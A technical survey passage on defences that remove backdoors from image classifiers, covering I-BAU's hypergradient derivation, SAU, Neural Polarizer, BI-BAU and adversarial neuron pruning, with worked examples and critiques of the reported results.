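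In the same setting, I-BAU lowered the ASR quickly and more smoothly, often within one outer step, and kept slightly higher clean accuracy. However, I-BAU differs from the comparison method both in finding its perturbation by gradient ascent on the average loss and in correcting the outer gradient. Zeng and colleagues do not report results for gradient ascent without the correction, so the source of the improvement is unclear. Alternating updates can work with a better search for the perturbation. For example, *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) describes training against one universal perturbation with alternating or simultaneous gradient steps, using normalised gradients to update the perturbation. The simultaneous version requires almost no more computation than ordinary training.

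### What Danskin's theorem requires

The theorem concerns the function φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ). As Mądry and colleagues state it, S has to be compact (for a perturbation, a size limit that includes its own edge is enough), g has to be differentiable in θ for every δ, and that gradient has to be continuous in θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

φ′(θ; h) = max over the maximisers δ* of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

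If there is only one maximiser, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), the gradient of g with δ* held fixed. The theorem does not require convexity, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also gives it without that condition. In a different version, given in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), g must be convex in the outer variable, and the gradient at any maximiser is then a subgradient of φ, a generalised slope that exists even where φ has a kink. So the remark by Zeng and colleagues about convexity is wrong for the theorem as Danskin proved it.

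Their other objection, that gradient ascent on a network's loss finds local maxima at best, is sound. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the theorem still gives a useful direction there. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, but says adversarial training works well in practice.

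A further problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues inferred from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers φ. Latorre and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). For example, suppose two perturbations give the losses θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, which tie at θ = (0, 0). A small step against the gradient of the first loss leads to (−s, −2s), where s > 0. The first loss falls to −5s, but the second rises to 3s, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 3s. A step to (−s, 0) would have lowered both losses.

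Near-ties are plausible for universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for the same network by reshuffling the images, and these were almost perpendicular to one another. However, Latorre and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training did better than their corrected steps on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU activations, and they could not explain why.

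### The correction to the gradient

Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the inner search returns for weights θ, and let ψ(θ) = H(δ(θ), θ) be the resulting loss. A change in the weights affects ψ directly, and it also affects ψ by moving the perturbation. The chain rule gives both parts:

∇ψ(θ) = ∇_θ H + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇_δ H

The first term is the direct gradient, the only term that simple alternation uses. The second term is a correction, which multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the perturbation, ∇_δ H, by the response ∇δ(θ), a matrix that describes how the perturbation shifts when the weights change. Zeng and colleagues call the sum the implicit hypergradient.

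To obtain the response, suppose that the search ends at a stationary point, where ∇_δ H = 0, and that it does so for all nearby weights too. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

∇²_δδ H · ∇δ(θ) + ∇²_δθ H = 0, and therefore ∇δ(θ) = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

provided that the matrix of second derivatives ∇²_δδ H has an inverse. But if the search really ends at a stationary point, the correction multiplies the response by zero and vanishes. The direct gradient is then already complete. The correction matters only when the search stops early, and in that case the formula for the response is an approximation. Zeng and colleagues justify it by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate inaccurate second derivatives.

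A case with one number d for the perturbation and one number t for the weights shows what the correction does. Let

H(d, t) = −(a/2)d² + b·d·t, with a = 2, b = 1 and t = 4

1. The slope in d is bt − ad, which is zero at d = bt/a = 2. The maximum of H is b²t²/(2a), so its true gradient in t is b²t/a = 2.
2. Suppose the search stops early, at d = 1. The direct gradient is b·d = 1, only half the true value.
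3. The remaining slope in d is 4 − 2 = 2, and the response is b/a = 0.5. The correction is 0.5 × 2 = 1.
4. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2, the true gradient.

If the search had reached d = 2, the remaining slope and the correction would both be zero, and the direct gradient alone would be 2. Because H is quadratic, the response is the same at every d, so the correction is exact everywhere in this example. A network's loss is not quadratic, so the correction becomes less reliable the further the search is from a stationary point.

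The correction can point the wrong way. If a = −2, H curves upward in d and has no interior maximum. At d = 1 and t = 4, the direct gradient is still 1, but the remaining slope is 6, the response is −0.5 and the correction is −3. The direct gradient and the correction add up to −2, which is the gradient of the minimum of H. The largest H within a limit |d| ≤ C is at d = C, where the gradient is C. A network's loss may curve upward in some directions of δ and downward in others.

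The size limit causes a related error. If the worst perturbation lies at the edge of the allowed region, the loss still increases outwards, so ∇_δ H is not zero. The true correction is zero, because the perturbation can only move along the edge, at right angles to the gradient. The formula ignores the edge and generally gives a nonzero value. A large C makes it less likely that the worst perturbation lies at the edge.

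### The algorithm

The defender supplies the backdoored network, the clean set, a size limit and two step sizes. Each round then has five steps:

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take several steps of gradient ascent on H to find a harmful δ, with the weights fixed.
3. Compute the direct gradient ∇_θ H and the remaining slope ∇_δ H.
4. Approximate the correction with an iterative solver and add it to the direct gradient.
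5. Move the weights a small step against the sum.

Storing the full matrices in step 4 would be impractical. For ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights, the response matrix for a CIFAR-10 perturbation would have about 36 billion entries. The solver instead looks for a vector v that satisfies ∇²_δδ H · v = ∇_δ H, and the correction is then −(∇²_δθ H)ᵀ v. Standard deep-learning software can compute both matrix-vector products without storing the matrices. The method also needs only the final δ, so memory use does not grow with the number of search steps.

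Zeng and colleagues used five solver iterations, and a single round was enough for most attacks with one target class. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for the main experiments and 0.0001 against WaNet, while the example command in the official code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses three rounds and a learning rate of 0.001. BackdoorBench, a benchmark that later re-tested the method, defaults to ten rounds and ten solver iterations in its implementation, *defense.i_bau*. Zeng and colleagues also report that their experiments needed more rounds on two other models of graphics card, and they recommend the card they used for reproducing their exact results.

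### What the theorems assume

The convergence theorem bounds the error of the approximate hypergradient after t inner steps by

[c₁ + c₂(1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q)]·ρ(t) + c₃·qᵗ

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants for the current weights, q is below 1, and ρ(t) measures how far the inner solution still is from its limit. Both terms shrink to zero as t grows. The bound concerns the accuracy of one gradient. It does not show that the outer steps lead to a network without a backdoor.

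To prove the bound, Zeng and colleagues assume that the first and second derivatives of H change smoothly, that the inner search converges, and that H is strongly convex in δ, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. The last condition probably has the wrong sign. I-BAU searches for a maximum, and gradient ascent on an upward-curving function moves outwards without settling. The argument works if H curves downward in every direction instead.

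Neither version describes a deep network, whose loss can curve both upward and downward. The downward version fails even for a linear classifier, because its cross-entropy loss is convex in the input and the worst perturbation therefore lies at the edge of the allowed region rather than at a stationary point inside it.

Two more theorems ask how far robustness on the clean set carries over to new images. For a linear classifier with weights of norm at most C_θ and images of norm at most χ, the error rate under a perturbation of size at most C is, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no more than

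R + 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

where R is the share of clean images that the perturbed classifier gets wrong or gets right only by a narrow margin. The bound tightens as the clean set grows. A comparable bound for adversarial training has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of input values, so one shared perturbation should be easier to generalise from. The bound is loose, though. With 5,000 images, C = 10 and weights of norm 1, the second term alone is at least 0.28.

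The theorem for neural networks assumes limits on the size of every weight matrix and on how steep each activation function is. The bound multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch its input, and for a deep network this product can be enormous. The bound also rises slowly with n, the number of clean images, although Zeng and colleagues conclude that more clean images tighten it. One factor shrinks roughly as ln(n)/√n, but another contains a₁ = a₀(1 + m·√n·C), where a₀ limits the first layer's weights and m is that layer's width. This second factor grows with √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the first and leaves the ln(n) growth.

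Their measurements are more encouraging than the formula. The gap between the error on the clean set and the error on new images was 1.67 points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. They also found smaller gaps in wider networks and took this to confirm the theorem, although the bound grows with width. The three networks in that comparison also differed in design, so width may not be the cause.

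### The original experiments

The 2021 experiments cover eleven attacks, seven in the main text and four in an appendix. The main text covers BadNets, Blend, the Trojan attack with a square and with a watermark, two nearly invisible patterns (ℓ₀, limited in the number of pixels it changes, and ℓ₂, limited in total size), and Smooth, a pattern without the high-frequency traces that many triggers leave. The datasets are CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, the network was small, with six convolutional layers, and the defender had 5,000 images from the test set.

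The six baselines are Neural Cleanse, NAD, fine-pruning, DeepInspect, TABOR, and training with differential privacy. Like Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR reconstruct triggers. DeepInspect trains a generator to do this, while TABOR refines Neural Cleanse. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of each example, so unlike the other methods, it needs the poisoned training data. On CIFAR-10 it cut clean accuracy to between 10% and 16%.

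| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR before | ASR, Neural Cleanse | ASR, NAD | ASR, I-BAU | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, NAD | Clean accuracy, I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28% | 8.76% | 11.66% | 12.30% | 84.94% | 78.72% | 83.35% |
| Blend | 99.78% | 33.96% | 13.02% | 12.96% | 84.82% | 77.48% | 82.30% |
| Invisible, ℓ₀ | 100% | 8.78% | 7.22% | 9.54% | 85.36% | 65.08% | 84.08% |
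| Invisible, ℓ₂ | 100% | 8.08% | 12.56% | 7.48% | 85.26% | 43.18% | 83.48% |
| Smooth | 99.24% | 46.88% | 54.38% | 18.30% | 85.34% | 77.22% | 83.46% |
| Trojan, square | 99.66% | 8.02% | 7.84% | 9.82% | 84.76% | 51.86% | 83.18% |
| Trojan, watermark | 99.96% | 6.02% | 0.82% | 3.42% | 84.92% | 56.84% | 83.58% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 85.02% | 82.88% | 2.34% | 10.46% | 86.38% | 75.70% | 80.34% |

Neural Cleanse did about as well as I-BAU on five of the eight attacks but failed on Blend, Smooth and the all-to-all attack. I-BAU kept ASR below 20% in every row without a large loss of clean accuracy. Fine-pruning worked only against Smooth, where its ASR of 9.44% was the lowest of any method.

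Two details make the CIFAR-10 results look better than a defender could expect. Zeng and colleagues measured I-BAU's ASR once its clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective baseline for each attack. A defender who cannot measure ASR does not know which baseline that is or when to stop. They also treat an ASR near 10% as random guessing. If ASR leaves out images of the target class, a clean network with 85% accuracy would score only about 2%, since its errors would spread over nine wrong classes. An ASR of 10% to 13% would then mean the backdoor still partly works.

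On the traffic signs, Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU for 100 rounds against every attack. ASR fell to between 0.04% and 5.11%, and clean accuracy rose slightly in every case, to between 97.75% and 99.44%. NAD's clean accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%. They attribute this to NAD's default preprocessing, which flips images at random and so changes the meaning of some signs. A defender could turn the flipping off, so the comparison understates NAD's performance.

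I-BAU was also tested on models with seven triggers, each with its own target class. On CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets, Neural Cleanse found no trigger. I-BAU lowered the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but it needed more than 200 rounds, and clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. NAD lowered the ASR slightly further, to 10.93%, at almost the same accuracy. I-BAU removed the Trojan triggers first, perhaps because optimised triggers resemble the perturbations its inner search finds. On the traffic signs, where seven of the 43 classes were targets, I-BAU lowered the average ASR to 4.18% and fine-pruning lowered it to 9.38%, both with clean accuracy above 99%.

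Against the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10, I-BAU worked less well when the attacker had poisoned less of the training data. It left an ASR of 3.42% when 20% of the data was poisoned, 9.78% at 5% and 13.08% at 0.5%. Neural Cleanse left 6.02%, 5.58% and 12.90% at the same rates, so its results varied no more than I-BAU's, although Zeng and colleagues call I-BAU the least sensitive method. With 100 clean images, I-BAU still lowered the watermark's ASR to 4.00%.

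I-BAU was the fastest method. In the attacks with one target, it brought ASR below 20% in 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 on the traffic signs, and Zeng and colleagues report an average of 7.35 seconds. Neural Cleanse took 385 and 1,865 seconds, and NAD took about 80 on both. They claim a speed-up of more than 13 times over the most efficient baseline, but by their timings it was about 10 to 12 times over NAD, and less over fine-pruning, which took 45 seconds on CIFAR-10. Only someone with the real trigger can tell when ASR has fallen below 20%, so a defender without it would not know when to stop.

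### Triggers that no single perturbation can imitate

The appendix reports tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 that do not fit the formula x + δ. One replaces the whole image with a picture of Hello Kitty. Two others are WaNet and the input-aware attack. The fourth, the hidden-trigger attack, hides the trigger's effect in faintly altered, correctly labelled training images.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after I-BAU | Clean accuracy, before and after |
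|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image replaced | 100% | 0% | 83.82% → 82.12% |
| WaNet | 99.62% | 10.80% | 94.36% → 92.86% |
| Input-aware | 99.20% | 9.58% | 87.28% → 86.46% |
| Hidden trigger, 90 rounds | 89.00% | 0.23% | 73.41% → 84.06% |

The first row gives little information about how often the attack fails, because every triggered input is the same picture, so ASR can only be 0% or 100%. For the hidden trigger, Zeng and colleagues raised the attack strength from 16 to 50 because the original setting reached an ASR of only 18.30% in their experiments.

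The results for WaNet and the input-aware attack are harder to explain, because I-BAU's inner step adds the same values to every image, which neither of these triggers does. Zeng and colleagues leave a theory of this success to future work. Training on 5,000 clean images may have weakened these backdoors even without the perturbations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images would have tested this, but for these four attacks the paper reports only the figures before and after I-BAU.

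## What did later adversarial unlearning methods change?

I-BAU uses one perturbation for all images, so it cannot reproduce a warp or a trigger computed separately for each image. Later methods compute a separate perturbation for each clean image and keep a copy of the backdoored network, either to guide the search for perturbations or as a fixed part of the repaired model.

### Perturbations that fool both models

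The reasoning behind I-BAU also applies to ordinary adversarial training. A network that classifies images correctly under every perturbation within a size limit will withstand any trigger that changes each image by no more than that limit. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from this guarantee in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, but argue that most adversarial examples are unrelated to the backdoor and that training against all of them lowers clean accuracy.

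Their method, SAU, targets shared adversarial examples, which are perturbed images that the backdoored model and the model under repair both assign to the same wrong class. For example, if a trigger makes the backdoored model classify a cat as an airplane, and the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired model also classifies the triggered picture as an airplane, which makes it a shared adversarial example. If the repaired model has no shared adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, then no trigger within that limit still works. This argument covers only images on which the trigger worked before the repair, which is nearly all images for most backdoored models.

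For each clean image x with label y, SAU first searches for a perturbation ε that maximises

(λ₃/2)·[ℓ(f_θ(x + ε), y) + ℓ(f_b(x + ε), y)] − λ₄·JS(f_θ(x + ε), f_b(x + ε))

Here f_b is the backdoored model, which stays fixed, f_θ is the model under repair, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities are. The first part rewards perturbations that fool both models, and the second rewards those on which the models agree. SAU then updates the weights θ to minimise

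λ₁·ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − λ₂·log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that f_θ gives to the class that f_b chose for the perturbed image. The second term applies only if f_b chose a wrong class. If f_b says "airplane" and f_θ gives that class a probability of 0.9, the term is 2.30 (with λ₂ = 1). At a probability of 0.1 it is only 0.11.

The two models are identical when the repair starts, so at first they share every adversarial example. The search for these examples differs from ordinary adversarial training only after the repair has changed the weights.

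Wei and colleagues tested SAU's search and its loss separately by replacing each with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. They used Tiny ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned and averaged five runs. Against the Blend attack, SAU left an ASR of 0.02% and a clean accuracy of 51.47%. With the ordinary search, ASR stayed at 69.22%. With SAU's search but the ordinary loss, which trains the model to give the correct class for perturbed images, ASR was 1.77% but clean accuracy fell to 38.35%. These results indicate that SAU's search removes the backdoor and its milder loss protects clean accuracy.

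SAU's loss only moves the model away from the backdoored model's answer, so triggered images can still be misclassified. In the main test against Blend on Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced the attack success rate to 0.06%, but only 25.27% of triggered images returned to their original class, about half the clean accuracy of 50.30%.

With clean images equal to 5% of the training data, SAU lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 to below 2% for BadNets, SIG and the input-aware attack, and to 6.14% for Blend. In the same tests, I-BAU left ASR at 13.99% for Blend and 63.36% for the input-aware attack. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU left ASR between 56% and 98% for BadNets, Blend, the input-aware attack and a smooth low-frequency trigger. SAU lowered it to less than 1% for all four and reduced clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

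SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size limit, which allowed no pixel value to change by more than 0.2. WaNet's largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because SAU also removed the BadNets backdoor. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white BadNets patch on a dark background changes some of them by almost 1. The guarantee does not cover changes that large, so something else must explain why SAU removed that backdoor.

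### A filter inside an unchanged network

In 2023, Zhu, Wei and colleagues proposed *Neural Polarizer*, which inserts one small layer into the backdoored network and trains only that layer, leaving the original weights unchanged. The name comes from optical polarizers, which let light waves of some orientations through and block others.

The layer is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. The convolution computes each output channel as a weighted sum of all the input channels at the same position in the image, so the layer can weaken a combination of channels that carries the trigger and pass on the rest. With 512 channels, the convolution has 512 × 512, or about 262,000, weights. The layer starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and trains briefly on clean images before the main training begins.

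The main training repeats three steps for each clean image:

1. Take the wrong class to which the network currently gives the highest score, and treat it as the suspected target.
2. Search for a perturbation, within a size limit, that pushes the image towards that class.
3. Update the filter to keep the clean image's label, lower the probability of the suspected target on the perturbed image, and raise that of the correct class.

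The suspected target can differ from image to image, so the defender does not need to know whether the attack is all-to-one or all-to-all. The filter also learns the correct answer for perturbed images, unlike SAU.

Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average ASR from 95.17% to 1.62% and clean accuracy from 92.95% to 90.75%. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR fell from 89.90% to 2.17% and clean accuracy from 56.47% to 50.54%. The method also withstood an attacker who used adversarial training while planting the backdoor. In four such tests, ASR was between 3.92% and 5.22% after the method was applied, compared with between 24.54% and 94.30% after I-BAU.

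Training the filter on clean images alone lowered the ASR for BadNets to 1.18%, so the BadNets result is little evidence that adversarial training helped. Clean-image training left the ASR for Blend at 99.63%, so the perturbed images were essential against Blend. Zhu and colleagues place the filter near the end of the network because it reduced accuracy in early layers.

This repair can erase the backdoor only in the weaker sense that the trigger no longer works. The earlier layers still respond to the trigger, and the later layers still connect that response to the target class, so deleting the inserted layer restores the original backdoored model with its full ASR. The same holds for Arazzi and Nocera's low-rank adapter if the defender keeps it separate from the network's weights. An ASR of 1.62% is therefore compatible with a backdoor that is entirely intact in the weights. Methods that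 retrain the whole network could in principle also block the trigger without removing the backdoor, by learning a filter spread across many layers.

### Unlearning as a third task

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a separate group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), aim for erasure in the stronger sense. They borrow from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks often lose the ability to do an earlier task while learning a later one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Most continual learning work tries to prevent this, but a defender wants the network to forget the backdoor and nothing else.

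Zhu and colleagues describe a repaired model as having gone through three tasks in order: learning to classify clean images, learning the backdoor, and unlearning it. In ordinary poisoned training, the order of the first two is different, because the network learns the backdoor within the first few passes over the data and the clean task more slowly. They argue that this order does not matter if the tasks are independent. When they trained a network in both orders, it reached similar accuracy and attack success rate. However, they tested only BadNets on CIFAR-10, and each stage included a few examples from the other task.

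Unlearning is complete, in their definition, if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered images. To find out what this requires, they assume that the network's output changes linearly with its weights, an approximation that holds for very wide networks. Let θ_c be the weights after the clean task, θ_b after the backdoor and θ_u after unlearning, and let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights for input x. The repaired model differs from the clean one on x by

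g(x) · [(θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)]

For clean images, they assume that the backdoor's step θ_b − θ_c is orthogonal to g(x), so the unlearning step must be orthogonal to g(x) too. For triggered images, they conclude that the unlearning step must exactly reverse the backdoor's step. They therefore require the unlearning task to align with the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean task.

They call this condition necessary, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient. The difference on triggered images is zero whenever θ_u − θ_c is orthogonal to their gradients, which can happen even when θ_u ≠ θ_c.

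The condition is hard to meet when the tasks overlap. For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the backdoor changes them from their clean values of (3, 0) to (3, 2).

1. A clean image has gradient (1, 0) and a triggered image (0, 1). The backdoor raises the triggered image's output from 0 to 2. An unlearning step of (0, −2) along the triggered gradient undoes this, and the clean image's output stays at 3.
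2. Now let the triggered gradient be (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the clean one. The backdoor raises the triggered output from 1.8 to 3.4. A step along this gradient that restores 1.8 is (−0.96, −1.28), and it lowers the clean output from 3 to 2.04.

### Blind inversion

The defender has no triggered images, so the defender uses adversarial examples instead. Zhu and colleagues derive that the backdoored model should assign each example to the target class, while a clean model should still label it correctly. But the defender has no clean model either. Recovering an unknown input through an unknown model is called blind inversion, so the method is named Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU).

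BI-BAU handles both unknowns with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating unobserved data under the current model and updating the model to fit the estimate. The model under repair stands in for the clean model. In the expectation step, BI-BAU searches for a perturbed image x̃ that maximises

−ℓ(f_b(x̃), t) − λ₁·D + λ₂·[⟨z(x̃) − z(x), w_b − w⟩ − cos(β + k·90°)]

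- The first term is high when the backdoored model f_b assigns x̃ to the target class t.
- D is low when the model under repair gives x̃ its correct label and treats it much as f_b treats the unperturbed image.
- z is the input to the network's final layer, and w_b and w are that layer's weights before the repair and now. The product rewards changes to z along the direction that the repair has been removing from the final layer.
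- β is the angle between the change in z and the clean image's own z. The cosine term favours an angle of 180° − k·90°, so k = 1 favours a change at right angles to the clean features and a smaller k favours one that works against them.

In the maximisation step, BI-BAU trains the model on the clean image and on x̃, both with the correct label, and adds two terms that depend on d, the difference between the backdoored weights and the current ones:

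γ₁ / (1 + dᵀF_u d) + γ₂·dᵀF_c d

F_c and F_u are Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly the weights affect predictions on clean images and on adversarial examples, respectively. The F_c term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images, much like the penalty in BAERASER, while the F_u term encourages changes to weights that matter for the adversarial examples.

BI-BAU searches for images that fool the backdoored model but that the model under repair classifies correctly, whereas SAU searches for images that fool both. When the repair starts, the two models are identical, so no image can meet both of BI-BAU's requirements, and the weight difference w_b − w is zero. The search can work as intended only after the weights have begun to change.

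If the target class is unknown, BI-BAU replaces the first term with +ℓ(f_b(x̃), y), which rewards any wrong answer from the backdoored model. Unless noted, the results below are for this version, because defenders usually don't know the target class.

### BI-BAU against the original triggers

Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. In the table, the Refool attack adds faint reflections to images, and the ISSBA attack hides a different invisible pattern in each image.

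| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR before | ASR, I-BAU | ASR, SAU | ASR, BI-BAU | Clean accuracy, before and after BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.70% | 1.50% | 2.40% | 1.10% | 90.00% → 88.06% |
| Blend | 100% | 46.40% | 8.00% | 0.20% | 90.98% → 88.27% |
| WaNet | 99.90% | 2.80% | 1.82% | 1.20% | 87.28% → 86.63% |
| Refool | 99.30% | 12.30% | 3.10% | 4.10% | 91.25% → 87.24% |
| Input-aware | 99.90% | 4.30% | 6.80% | 0.60% | 91.96% → 88.73% |
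| ISSBA | 99.10% | 9.60% | 12.10% | 1.40% | 88.18% → 85.33% |
| SIG | 99.44% | 93.62% | 35.22% | 0.51% | 88.81% → 78.29% |
| Narcissus | 99.78% | 99.68% | 10.30% | 2.24% | 91.18% → 82.30% |

The average attack success rate was 1.41% after BI-BAU, compared with 9.96% after SAU and 33.77% after I-BAU. BI-BAU reduced clean accuracy most on the clean-label attacks SIG and Narcissus, by 10.5 and 8.9 points respectively.

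The comparison is also least fair for these two attacks. Zhu and colleagues used k = 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus. For Refool, SIG and Narcissus, they also reduced γ₂ from 1 to 0.01 and raised the learning rate fivefold. Like NAD's tuning for each attack, this requires knowledge of the attack that a defender lacks.

BI-BAU's results on other datasets are less one-sided. On the German traffic signs, with a different network (VGG19), it left an average ASR of 3.53% over seven attacks and lowered clean accuracy from 96.66% to 93.87%. SIG still had an ASR of 17.88%. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues report an average ASR of 1.90%, but the eight results in the same row average 4.4%, with a clean accuracy of 41.1%. BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers after separating out the features of ordinary images, did better, leaving an ASR of 1.40% at the same clean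 accuracy. SIG's ASR on Tiny ImageNet was 8.50% in one experiment and 26.57% in another.

Much of the reduction in ASR comes from adversarial training itself. On four CIFAR-10 attacks, BI-BAU without its additional terms left an average ASR of 5.32%, and the full method left 1.60%. The additional terms make a larger difference when an attacker retrains the repaired model on a few poisoned examples.

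Zhu and colleagues also designed attacks against their method, BI-BAU, in which the attacker trains the network to represent triggered images much like ordinary images of the target class. BI-BAU still lowered the attack success rate to 2.30% and 9.60%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. They acknowledge that a stronger overlap between the two kinds of representation could defeat the method.

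### What each search assumes about the trigger

| Method | Perturbation | What the search looks for | Size limit on CIFAR-10 (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | Universal, the same for every image | High average loss on the correct labels | 10 in total size (ℓ₂) | One added pattern works on nearly all images |
| SAU | Shared, one per image for both models | The same wrong class from both models | 0.2 per pixel value | The change to each image stays within the limit |
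| Neural polarizer | Per-example | The wrong class with the highest score | 3 in total size (ℓ₂) | A push towards that class resembles the trigger's effect |
| BI-BAU | Inverted, one per image | A wrong class from the backdoored model and the correct class from the model under repair | About 0.1 per pixel value | A clean model would ignore the trigger, and its features differ from ordinary ones |

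The methods differ in their losses as well as their perturbations, so their results alone cannot show which perturbation is best. In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the filter and changing the perturbation. Against the low-frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, a universal perturbation with no target class left an ASR of 75.42%, and a per-example one left 17.24%. Pushing each image towards its suspected target lowered the ASR to 0.21%.

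With the true target class given to the search, the universal perturbation left an attack success rate of 0.01% and the per-example one left 0.08%. Universal perturbations were also slightly better against Blend (0.03% versus 0.83%) but worse against sample-specific invisible triggers (2.46% versus 0.83%). So lacking a target class seems to have hurt the universal search more than using one pattern for all images did.

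In BI-BAU's tests on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the version that knows the target did worse, leaving an average ASR of 4.80%, more than three times that of the version that does not. On the traffic signs, ASR was 13.36% with the target known and 3.53% without, but most of that gap came from Blend, which the version with the known target left at 67.77%. Knowing the target helped on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, where ASR was 2.94% with it and 5.40% without.

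## How does perturbing neurons expose a backdoor?

I-BAU and the methods that followed it search for a harmful change to the images, but a defender can instead search for a harmful change to the network. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, rescaled the weights and biases of a network's neurons by limited amounts, chosen to raise the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks failed under smaller changes than clean ones did, and most of their wrong answers were the target class, although no image contained a trigger. Based on this finding, their repair method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), removes the neurons most sensitive to the rescaling.

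### Rescaling neurons until the network fails

A neuron with weights w and bias b turns the outputs h of the previous layer into σ(wᵀh + b), where σ is the layer's non-linear function. The perturbation assigns two numbers to each neuron, δ for its weights and ξ for its bias, which change the output to

σ((1 + δ)·wᵀh + (1 + ξ)·b)

All the weights of a neuron share one δ, so the perturbation turns the neuron up or down without changing the pattern it responds to. To find the most harmful values, the defender solves

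max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

where L is the average loss on the clean set, n is the number of neurons, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's own number. The budget ε limits the change, so with ε = 0.3 no weight or bias can change by more than 30%. The solution is an adversarial neuron perturbation. Neither the trigger nor the target class appears in the problem.

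Wu and Wang compared a clean ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with two backdoored versions, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. Both backdoors had "airplane" as the target class. For each network, they ran 300 steps of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.001, from a random starting point, at perturbation budgets up to 0.3. Error rates rose with the budget in all three networks, but were always higher in the backdoored networks at the same budget. The clean network tended to misclassify images as a non-target class, such as "cat", while the backdoored networks classified most of their misclassified images as "airplane".

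Poisoning also changes the class sizes, which alone could explain the drift. The BadNets attack relabels 5% of the images in the nine other classes as airplanes, so the training set has 7,250 "airplanes" and 4,750 images of each other class. Wu and Wang therefore trained a second clean network on equally unbalanced data, with extra genuine airplanes in place of the poisoned images. Its error rate under perturbation was about the same as the first clean network's, and it classified far fewer images as airplanes than the BadNets network did. They also tested a network with a SIG backdoor. This attack keeps the class sizes equal because it alters only images already in the target class. That network was also more sensitive than the clean ones, and most of its errors were images misclassified as the target class.

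In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found the same drift to the target class in their own backdoored networks. However, their results varied widely when they repeated the search on the same network, and they suspect the random starting point is the cause.

### Why a silent neuron becomes visible

Wu and Wang's explanation relies on an observation from *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which describes backdoor neurons that respond to the trigger but are almost inactive on clean images. Suppose such a neuron makes the answer "airplane" more likely when active. On a clean image, its weighted input is 1.0 and its bias is −1.2. The non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

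1. Without a perturbation, the sum is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the output is 0.
2. With a budget of 0.4, the search can raise the weights by 40%, which makes the weighted input 1.4.
3. It can also shrink the bias by 40%, to −0.72.
4. The sum is now 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, so the neuron fires on a clean image and pushes the answer towards "airplane".

If the weighted input were negative, the search would shrink the weights instead. This neuron activates once the budget exceeds about 0.09, the value at which 1 + ε equals 1.2(1 − ε). A neuron with a bias of −3 would need a budget above 0.5. The explanation therefore holds only if the backdoor neurons are fairly close to firing on clean images.

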